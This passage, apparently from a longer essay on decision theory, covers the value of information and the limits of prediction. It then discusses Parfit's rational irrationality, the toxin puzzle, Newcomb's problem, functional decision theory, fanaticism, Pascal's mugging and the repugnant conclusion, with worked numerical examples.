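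The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests building this in by ranking each possibility according to the expected value of what the rescuers do in it. A possibility in which they block the right shaft by luck then scores five rather than ten, while one in which they leave both open scores nine.

Charlow later found a different counterexample to modus ponens, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*. Someone who enjoys smoking would rather smoke if he is going to get cancer anyway, and would also rather smoke if he isn't. So if he either gets cancer or doesn't, it is better to smoke. He must do one or the other, so by modus ponens it is better to smoke. Willer's method doesn't obviously help, because "he gets cancer or he doesn't" adds no information.

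The argument overlooks the fact that smoking makes cancer more likely. Suppose he values smoking without cancer at 100, not smoking without cancer at 95, smoking with cancer at 5 and not smoking with cancer at 0. If smoking raises his risk from 2% to 20%, the expected utilities are

EU(smoke) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 = 81

EU(don't smoke) = 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 0 = 93.1

Charlow reports a fairly broad consensus that Kolodny and MacFarlane's challenge to modus ponens can be met, but Caso (2025), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, agrees with them that the rule fails and offers a more conventional theory of "ought" to explain why. Willer's diagnosis seems the most natural for the miners, since the rescuers go wrong by treating a supposition as something they know. None of these philosophers thinks the rescuers should block a shaft. They disagree about how to describe the faulty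 inference. On any of their accounts, a reasoner who calculated the expected number of survivors would avoid it.

### When more information helps

Once a trustworthy adviser says where the miners are, the rescuers ought to block that shaft in both the objective and the evidence-relative senses, so the gap disappears and ten miners live instead of nine. An optimist could infer that a superintelligence would keep closing such gaps, because it would know far more than people do.

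I. J. Good proved a theorem in 1967 that supports this hope. It shows that free information never lowers expected utility for someone who maximises it. If e is a piece of evidence she might receive and a is an act she might choose, then

average over e of [max over a of EU(a, given e)] ≥ max over a of EU(a)

The left side is the value of waiting for the evidence and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Someone who waits can always ignore the evidence and do what she would have done without it, so she doesn't expect to lose by waiting. She expects to gain if some possible finding would make a different act better.

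Suppose a scout looks for the miners and names the correct shaft 95% of the time. The rescuers should block the shaft he names, which saves 9.5 miners on average. If he is right only 80% of the time, blocking that shaft would save eight on average, so they should ignore him and save nine. Either way, they can expect to save at least as many miners as they would without him.

The theorem is about averages, though. One time in twenty, the better scout names the wrong shaft, and the rescuers lose all ten miners when they would have lost only one without his help. They reasoned correctly before and after hearing from him, but the extra information moved them further from the objectively best choice.

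Good's proof also needs several assumptions. Getting the evidence must take no time, money or other resources. The person must know what she might learn, update her probabilities by the standard rule and then maximise expected utility. The act of looking must not change her options, how likely the outcomes are or how much she values them.

These assumptions often fail. If the scout takes an hour and the water arrives in ten minutes, his report comes too late to be useful. Learning who the murderer is can spoil a detective novel. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public information can also prevent useful agreements. If everybody learned today whose houses would burn down this year, nobody could insure against fire, and people who now share the risk might all have preferred not to know. In Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice,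 it is rational under some theories of choice to pay to avoid learning the forecast.

Another exception concerns the rule of choice itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. One version of her rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the 95% reliable scout has only a 50% chance of getting through, and otherwise returns with nothing. If he does name a shaft, blocking it scores 10 × 0.95² ≈ 9.03, which beats nine, so the rescuers would follow his advice. But waiting for him carries a 2.5% chance that everyone dies, and the plan as a whole scores

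9 × 0.975² + 1 × 0.475² ≈ 8.78

So rescuers who follow this rule would rather not hear from him, even though waiting would save 9.25 miners on average. Some critics treat results like this as a reason to reject the rule.

### What more intelligence cannot supply

Good's theorem applies to information that somebody can get. A more intelligent reasoner would certainly get more from the same evidence. It might locate the miners from their shift rota or from faint vibrations in the rock, where a human rescuer would notice nothing. But there is a limit to this, which we can see from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities:

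P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

Here A and B are the two possible locations and E is all the available evidence. If that evidence is equally likely wherever the miners are, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay even. A superintelligence could calculate that factor perfectly, but it would still be 1. Like the human rescuers, the superintelligence should leave both shafts open, and one miner would die.

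Many facts about the past may be out of reach in the same way. If a dying man whispered something alone in a room and nothing recorded it, there may be no evidence left to analyse. New measurements can sometimes help, but they require access to the world and can come too late.

Other people create a different problem because they can react to predictions. Suppose a woman has decided to take the bridge if she hears a forecast that she will take the tunnel, and the tunnel if she hears that she will take the bridge. No forecast that she hears can be correct, however intelligent the forecaster is. Turing used a similar trick in his proof about the limits of computer programs. The forecaster could still be right by keeping the forecast from her, but an adviser has to tell people things they can react to.

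Most people don't set out to defy predictions about them. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it, provided that their reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose that when a forecaster announces that a fraction x of drivers will take the bridge, 0.9 − 0.6x of them take it. The forecaster can solve x = 0.9 − 0.6x and announce 56.25%, which will then be correct. Opponents are harder to predict. If a footballer tosses a coin in private to decide which side to aim a penalty at, even a brilliant goalkeeper has only a 50% chance of guessing the side.

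Some systems are chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. If an error doubles at regular intervals, measuring a thousand times more accurately lets us forecast only about ten intervals further with the same accuracy, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measuring a million times more accurately adds about twenty intervals.

Weather may be even harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the atmosphere double much faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If he was right, detailed forecasts could never reach beyond a few weeks, however much measurements improved. Suppose Ruth has to decide in November whether to book a removal van for a day in February. Whether she objectively ought to book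 it may depend on whether the motorway will be icy that morning. A superintelligence could give her accurate odds of ice, which is enough to settle the evidence-relative ought, but it probably couldn't tell her whether there will be ice.

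## Can rational choices defeat the chooser's own aims?

Ruth can't know in November whether the motorway will be icy in February, so if the removal van gets stuck, her reasoning isn't at fault. But a person can know every relevant fact, care only about how her own life goes, choose rationally at each point, and still end up worse off than somebody who reasons differently.

### Stranded in the desert

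Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a traveller whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. Suppose the traveller is Ruth. She stops the only other driver and offers a large reward for a lift, which she can't pay until she gets home. Ruth is "never self-denying", which means that she never does what she believes will be worse for her. She is also transparent, because a blush or her tone of voice gives away every lie. Her trouble then follows in four steps:

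1. Once she is home, paying the driver will only cost her money.
2. She never does what she believes will be worse for her, so she won't pay.
3. She knows this about herself, so she can't sincerely promise to pay.
4. She can't lie convincingly either, so the driver leaves her in the desert.

It would help if she could decide now to keep her promise, but Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do.

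Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put numbers on a deadlier version. Being left behind costs the traveller the equivalent of $1,000,000, the driver wants $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If the driver recognises honest promises equally well, the expected losses are

Someone who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Someone who wouldn't: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

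Ruth makes no mistake by the standards of self-interest. She is harmed because she would refuse to pay, even though she never gets the chance to refuse.

### Making yourself irrational

The appeal of trustworthiness can make it seem that Ruth should have been trustworthy and that paying would have been rational all along. Parfit has another case in which the useful trait is madness. He calls it Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

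A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe within five minutes. The police need fifteen minutes to arrive. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious. So the man takes a drug that briefly makes him extremely irrational. He says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Because threats no longer work on him, the robber can only flee.

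Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but what the man does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". An act is not necessarily rational just because it was rational to become the kind of person who would do it.

### A reward for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you tomorrow morning, and you don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. You may not hire a hypnotist to implant the intention or arrange a penalty for not drinking it.

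The billionaire is offering Ruth a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, not for drinking it and being ill for a day. By tomorrow afternoon, the money will already be in her account or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She can see this tonight, so she expects not to drink it, and it is hard to see how she could intend to do something she is confident she won't do. As Mele (2021) puts the puzzle in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, she seems to have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin and no reason at all to drink it.

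In the desert case, paying the reward would at least benefit the driver who rescued her, whereas drinking the toxin benefits nobody. Kavka's case also shows that we can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us, since our intentions normally follow our reasons for acting. A more superstitious person might do better, because if she believed that taking the money and leaving the toxin would bring a curse on her, she could sincerely intend to drink it.

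### One more setting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the "self-torturer", a man who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting raises the current by too little for him to feel. Once a week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. The puzzle doesn't require anyone to trust him or read his intentions.

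He wants the $10,000 and can't feel the difference between this setting and the next, so he moves up. The same reasoning applies the next week. After 1,000 weeks, about nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain. He would rather have stayed at 0, even though each choice gave him what he wanted from it. Quinn thought most of us are like this man, since one more bite never makes anyone look fatter but very many bites do.

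The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Decision theorists commonly call such a loop irrational because other people can exploit it to take his money. Someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a dollar for each improvement, can end up with the computer she started with and three dollars less. If these theorists are right, the self-torturer is incoherent before he makes any choice. But his preferences are easy to understand, and knowing that they form a loop doesn't help him decide when to stop.

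Philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop somewhere, but they give different reasons. According to *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Quinn thought that a person should still follow a reasonable plan if he correctly foresaw everything that happened later, including his own preferences. On this view, if the man sensibly planned to stop at setting 15, he should stop there, even though he will prefer 16 once he gets there.

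Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think the self-torturer needs a plan. They compare avoiding severe pain to other "vague projects", such as writing a good book. No particular hour of work is essential to the book, but an author who stops working whenever she would rather do something else will never write it. She has to pass up the more attractive option often enough, though she doesn't have to on any particular occasion. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that every advance satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that an act can do this and still not be what he ought to do. Each of these accounts rejects the rule of always taking the option you now prefer, and the case seems to be a good reason to reject it.

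### Newcomb's problem

The most disputed case of this kind comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. Ruth sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast Ruth's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that Ruth would take that box alone. Ruth can now take the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

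| Ruth's choice | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory tells her to choose the act that would be the best news about her situation. If the predictor is right with probability p, then, counting each dollar as one unit of utility,

EU(one box) = p × 1,000,000

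EU(both boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

Causal decision theory tells her to choose the act that would bring about the best results. The predictor has gone, and nothing Ruth does now can change what is in the boxes. If she thinks there is a probability q that the million is there, then

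EU(one box) = q × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is. Neither calculation contains a mistake. They use different probabilities, and the rule of maximising expected utility doesn't determine which ones Ruth should use.

Suppose a friend can see into the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, he will want Ruth to take both boxes. So in the objective sense of "ought", she ought to take both, and she knows this without asking him. The miners' rescuers were right to choose an act they knew was not objectively best, but they had the excuse of not knowing which act was best. Ruth does know, which makes this a powerful argument for two-boxing.

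Similar problems can arise without a predictor. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that this is two Newcomb problems side by side. The other prisoner's two choices replace the predictor's two forecasts in the table. If the prisoners think alike, each one's choice is evidence of what the other will do.

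### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. One-boxers therefore ask why, if two-boxers are so smart, they aren't rich.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that the riches were "reserved for the irrational", because when two-boxers made their choice there was no million for them to take. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality if she wants to. On this view, it is unfair to compare people whose opaque boxes have different contents. Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whether the opaque box is full ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 against nothing).

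Lewis admitted, with regret, that one-boxers can consistently deny that a predictor could make rational people predictably poorer. Suppose a predictor promises a million to anybody she expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational. Once people believe her, that choice becomes rational by evidential standards, so no such game is possible. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument about riches doesn't settle the dispute.

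Evidential decision theory has its own problem in the smoking lesion case, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this case, a lesion in the arteries causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. Ruth would enjoy smoking, and giving it up can't protect her. Evidential decision theory still seems to recommend that she refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A refined version of the theory avoids this result, but the same refinement makes it recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

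### Can a theory be true if following it harms you?

The traveller who won't pay does badly by her own standards, but Parfit denies that this makes the theory she follows wrong. He calls a theory of self-interest "indirectly self-defeating" when people would be worse off if they were never self-denying. Under such a theory, people should do whatever would be best for them, which includes acquiring the most beneficial motives they can, so it doesn't require them to be never self-denying. Ruth should therefore have become trustworthy before she set out. Similarly, if a doctor tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and the patient dies after refusing to go, this doesn't show that the doctor was wrong.

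The theory could even be "self-effacing", meaning that it would require everyone to believe some other theory. Parfit doesn't think this would refute it either, since a theory of rationality could be true even if believing it were bad for us.

He makes the same point about consequentialism, the moral view that we ought to do whatever makes the outcome best. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do our work well. If we all became "pure do-gooders" who aimed only at the best outcome for the world, we would seldom act on these desires, and the outcome might be worse. Consequentialism would then imply that people should keep their other motives.

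This view implies that a person sometimes can't avoid acting irrationally, and Parfit accepts this. The man with the safe acts irrationally if he doesn't take the drug, and also once he has taken it.

### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier thought that a better theory of rationality would not have this result. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier's theory of constrained maximisation tells people to keep mutually beneficial agreements in prisoners' dilemmas and to maximise their own utility otherwise. People who accept this theory can join agreements that would exclude a known cheat. Gauthier concluded that the theory is correct, not just useful to believe. On his view, we should judge dispositions by how much they benefit us, and an act is rational if it comes from a beneficial disposition. Ruth would get her lift, and it would be rational for her to pay for it afterwards.

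Parfit tested this idea with a story about two transparent people on a desert island. One makes himself a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", since threatening someone who is certain to refuse is pointless. Then the threat-fulfiller has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. If the threat-ignorer acts on his disposition, they will both die.

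Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. In response, Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changed the story so that the disposition has already saved the man's life, which means he has gained from it overall, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, it is still rational for the man to refuse and die over the coconut.

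Gauthier could say instead that a disposition has to be beneficial at the time of acting. That would save the man on the island. But it would also allow Ruth to drop her trustworthiness as soon as she got home, if nobody would find out. Gauthier's aim was to show that keeping such promises is rational.

Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a simpler objection. In the early version of his argument, Gauthier started from the ordinary theory of self-interest and claimed that it implies we should believe his own theory. But the two theories contradict each other, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, what it implies we should believe isn't evidence of anything. More generally, the benefits of a belief don't make it true. A demon might reward everyone who believed that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie,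 and the belief would still be false.

### Sticking to a plan

Gauthier and Edward McClennen also defended resolute choice, the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when another option would now suit you better. They say a rational person deliberates in whatever way serves her concerns best, even if some of her resulting acts don't serve them. Someone who can plan to drink the toxin and stick to that plan gets the million. So they conclude that once she has sensibly adopted the plan, she is rationally required to drink.

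Michael Bratman's version is more modest. He thinks that planning creates a general pressure to carry on unless something is wrong with the plan, and that we should usually avoid changing a plan in ways we will later regret. The self-torturer will regret it if he abandons his stopping point every week. But Ruth would hardly regret not drinking the toxin, so avoiding regret gives her no reason to drink it. Bratman's view seems right about both cases, although it doesn't help Ruth win the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is no widespread agreement that drinking the toxin is rational, and many philosophers treat that conclusion as an objection to Gauthier and McClennen.

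### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed functional decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. They compare Ruth and the predictor to two calculators working out 6,288 + 1,048. If one displays 7,336, a working calculator on the other side of the world will display it too, although neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of Ruth's reasoning is in effect doing the same calculation as she is. So when Ruth imagines her reasoning reaching a different conclusion, she should also imagine a different prediction.

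So functional decision theory recommends one-boxing. It also recommends smoking in the lesion case, because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of what Ruth will decide. Unlike causal and evidential decision theory, it recommends that the traveller pay the driver after she gets home.

Functional decision theory's advice is harder to accept when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects Ruth to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that both boxes are full. Ruth sees the million, but under the theory she should still leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the desert problem, where many people think the traveller should pay. They add that Ruth would gladly have bound herself in advance to leave the $1,000, and that people who would take it almost always find the million missing.

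A follower of Parfit can grant all of this and still deny that leaving the money is rational, since a disposition worth having can produce an irrational act. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* uses his arguments this way, with the example of a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is too rational. If such a demon existed, people would be better off being irrational, but that benefit wouldn't make their choices rational.

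Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish Newcomb's problem from cases like this one. They argue that it is unfair to reward people for how they decide, as a predictor would if she paid only people who always chose the alphabetically first option. Newcomb's predictor cares only about what Ruth will do, and Ruth can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever her reasons. This is a good answer to the demon case but not to the island case, where the bomber also cares only about what his victim will do. If only an unconditional policy of refusal would have ended the slavery, functional decision theory seems to recommend refusing the coconut as well.

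The theory also lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if a logical fact were false. If Ruth's procedure recommends one-boxing, it does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would happen if it recommended two-boxing is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 did not equal 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They are optimistic about filling it, because mathematicians already reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

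### What greater intelligence would change

People already protect themselves from their own future choices. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and employees join pension schemes that take the money before they can spend it. An agent that could rewrite its own motives would have much better tools. It could make itself trustworthy before it entered the desert, or fix in advance the setting at which it would stop. If it could install an intention at will, it could collect Kavka's million, though it would be ill for a day if the intention lasted until the afternoon.

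Yudkowsky and Soares note that under causal decision theory, an agent should stop using the theory for future problems like Newcomb's if it can. But under the same theory, it should still take both boxes wherever the predictor has already made her forecast, so self-modification helps only if the agent does it before the forecast.

Progress in intelligence would also produce better predictors. Parfit remarked in 1984 that cheap and accurate lie detectors could make many more people transparent. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), opponents in game theory commonly model each other, so such predictions are not unusual. With Newcomb's payoffs, the two calculations conflict once the predictor is right slightly more than half the time. Copies of one computer program would predict each other far better than that. If two copies that reasoned causally played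 a prisoners' dilemma with the payoffs in the table above, each would betray the other and receive $1,000, instead of the $1,000,000 each would have received if both had cooperated.

The power to bind oneself can also cause harm. On the desert island, the first person to use it gained a slave. If one agent binds itself to carry out every threat, another binds itself to refuse every demand, and neither learns of the other's commitment in time, they may destroy each other even though each had good reason to bind itself.

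None of this settles whether Ruth should take one box or two. Both sides agree about the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the arithmetic, so a superintelligence would have no missing number to supply. It might think of a new argument, but it couldn't settle the question by looking at its winnings. A machine that reasoned causally would open an empty box and conclude, as Lewis did, that the predictor had rewarded irrationality, while a machine that reasoned evidentially would take the same empty box as proof that the first machine had chosen badly.

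## Can consistent principles require a choice that seems monstrous?

In Newcomb's problem, the worst that can happen to Ruth is that she goes home without a million dollars. Suppose instead that a rescue service can save 1,000 people for certain, or try something that has a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10²⁴ people and will otherwise save nobody. If it maximises the expected number of people saved, it should gamble:

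E(certain rescue) = 1,000

E(gamble) = 10⁻²⁰ × 10²⁴ = 10,000

By this measure the gamble is ten times better, even though there is a 99.999999999999999999% chance that a thousand people will die for nothing.

Philosophers call this preference fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that for any certain good and any chance, however small, some finite prize is big enough to make that chance of winning it better than the certain good. In the paper's main example, someone has $2,000 to give to charity. She can pay for mosquito nets that will definitely save one person from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist. If she maximises expected value, she should fund the research and let the person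 die, even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky gave the name "Pascal's mugging" to a similar problem, which Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway. He promises to use magic powers the next day to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. His expected gain from handing it over is

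(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can't find a mistake in the arithmetic, so he hands over the wallet.

The objection that bigger promises are less believable works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the prize grows. Pascal raises it himself when the mugger is still offering money, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. But if he thinks that a promise ten times as large is only five times less likely to be true, the mugger can win the argument by promising enough. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible claims about the long-term future. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument for buying it is that even everyday acts have some tiny chance of affecting what happens to humanity.

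### The devil's trades

Pascal could give up expected value, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is worth ten times as much but slightly less likely to work, and then he makes the same kind of offer again. If each trade cuts the chance by 1%, the tickets look like this:

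| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.004% |

Each trade looks excellent, since ten times as much life seems well worth a 1% cut in the chance of getting it. But anyone who accepts all thousand will almost certainly die that night. After about 4,600 trades, the chance is down to one in 10²⁰, as in the rescue case. (In the original story the devil cuts the chance by only 0.1% each time, but he talks fast and makes 50,000 trades in an hour.)

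There are three possible responses. One is to take every trade, which is fanaticism. Another is what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, which is refusing at some point to accept a slightly lower chance no matter how much bigger the prize is. The third is to deny that "better than" is transitive, and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

Every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has to take one of these ways out. If every trade is an improvement according to the theory, a series of trades can lead to a ticket with an arbitrarily small chance of winning. If "better than" is also transitive, that last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism. This argument doesn't assume that anyone should multiply probabilities by values.

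Giving up transitivity would leave Ruth with a loop of preferences like the self-torturer's, and the devil could charge her for going round it.

### The price of timidity

The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose the utility of saving n people is

u(n) = n ÷ (n + 10¹²)

For ordinary numbers, saving twice as many people is almost exactly twice as good. But no rescue can have a utility above 1, so

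EU(certain rescue) ≈ 0.000000001

EU(gamble) ≈ 0.00000000000000000001

The service should save the thousand people, and it should do so whenever the gamble's chance of success is below one in a billion, no matter how many people the gamble might save.

However, the same function implies that saving 10¹⁶ people for certain is better than a 99% chance of saving 10²⁴. That is a hundred million times as many people, but the limit makes the improvement too small to justify a 1% risk. Beckstead and Thomas give an example with a coin. In one gamble, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the other, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the limit, the extra second of misery matters more than the additional years of happy life, so the first gamble is better.

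A limit on how good the whole world can be also makes the value of helping people depend on distant events. If enough wonderful things happened long ago in galaxies that we can't reach, the world may already be near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. Even with a limit, a long shot can sometimes be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was happy too. Helping everybody alive would then add very little, because the world is almost certainly near the limit. Helping a few people only if the historians are wrong might add more, because in that case the world has more room to improve.

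Another timid approach is to ignore tiny probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But almost any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Suppose a raffle with ten million tickets decides which person a rescuer will save, and he ignores any outcome less likely than one in a million. He would have to ignore every possible result, although he is certain to save someone. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule so that it ignores only the very best and very worst possibilities, except to break ties. Even then, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it.

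### In defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks rejecting it is worse. He argues that our horror at it is weak evidence, since people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a one in 100 chance of being wrong as when it had a one in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure themselves against a 1% chance of catastrophe. If we treat a 1% chance as zero, we have little reason to trust our feelings about a chance of one in 10²⁰.

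The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once, so we can't rely on improbable gambles to succeed eventually. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, and that if enough of them take such gambles, some will succeed. This doesn't help much with the rescue case, because even if eight billion people each took the gamble every second, there would be only about one success every 400 years. His reply needs a far larger population, though he thinks the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers.

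His stronger arguments concern what people must accept if they reject fanaticism. They must either rank two pairs of gambles differently when only the scale of the prizes differs, or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices may also depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. And they may decline a gamble even though they know that learning about some remote civilisation would make them want to take it, whatever they learned. Tarsney (2024) similarly argues in *Against anti‐fanaticism* that our intuitions against fanaticism, taken in full generality, conflict with three very plausible principles.

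But fanatics have to give up plausible principles too. The St Petersburg gamble has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on. Its expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, but every possible prize is finite. So whatever Ruth wins, she should want to swap it for another go, even though the new gamble is identical to the one she just played. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory leads to a version of this problem, given some very weak assumptions.

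Fanatics are also likely to become obsessed with infinity. A future civilisation might have to choose between building an extremely good utopia and looking for a way to create infinite value, which is almost certainly impossible. If its members were fanatics, they would probably spend almost everything on the search, and they would keep going even as it failed because they could never be completely sure that it was hopeless.

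In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell shows that the general principles behind the arguments about distant events are inconsistent with fanaticism, and that only restricted versions of those principles support it. This weakens the case for fanaticism but doesn't make timidity more attractive.

### The repugnant conclusion

We can reach an equally disturbing conclusion without any risk at all. Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On a scale where 100 is an excellent life and anything above zero is worth living, consider three worlds:

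| World | Population | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 billion |
| A+ | The same billion at 101, and 999 billion others at 1 | 1,100 billion |
| Z | The same 1,000 billion people as in A+, all at 2 | 2,000 billion |

Everyone in A is better off in A+, and the extra people have lives worth living, so A+ seems at least as good as A. Z has the same people as A+, but they are all equally well off and their total welfare is higher, so Z seems better than A+. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. So we should prefer a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living to a billion people whose lives are excellent.

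Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It holds no matter how good the lives in A are or how close to zero the lives in Z are, as long as Z is big enough. He pictured the people in Z living on potatoes and listening to Muzak.

The argument uses no theory about how to add up welfare, but the conclusion also follows directly from the total view, on which the best population is the one with the most welfare in total. *Population Ethics*, an introductory survey, contrasts this with the average view, on which the best population has the highest average welfare. The average in A+ is only 1.1, so the average view avoids the conclusion by ranking A+ below A. But suppose we had to add one of two groups to A. Adding a million people in torment, at −50, would lower the average from 100 to about 99.9. Adding a billion people with good lives, at 50, would lower it to 75, so on the average view we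 should add the people in torment.

### What Arrhenius proved

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that this kind of trouble isn't peculiar to the total and average views. Each theorem lists conditions that any acceptable ranking of populations seems to need and shows that no ranking can meet them all. In one of the strongest, the conditions are roughly these:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, it is the better population.
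2. A slight loss to one better-off person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to her new level.
3. There is some number of people such that raising them all from barely good lives to excellent ones makes up for a slight loss to one person, however badly off she is.
4. There is some number of miserable lives that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living.
5. Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones.

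Like the devil's trades, the proof relies on a series of small changes, which are acceptable under the first four conditions but together violate the fifth. Both arguments assume that the ranking is transitive. The proof also assumes that a finite number of small steps lead from an excellent life to one barely worth living, which some philosophers deny.

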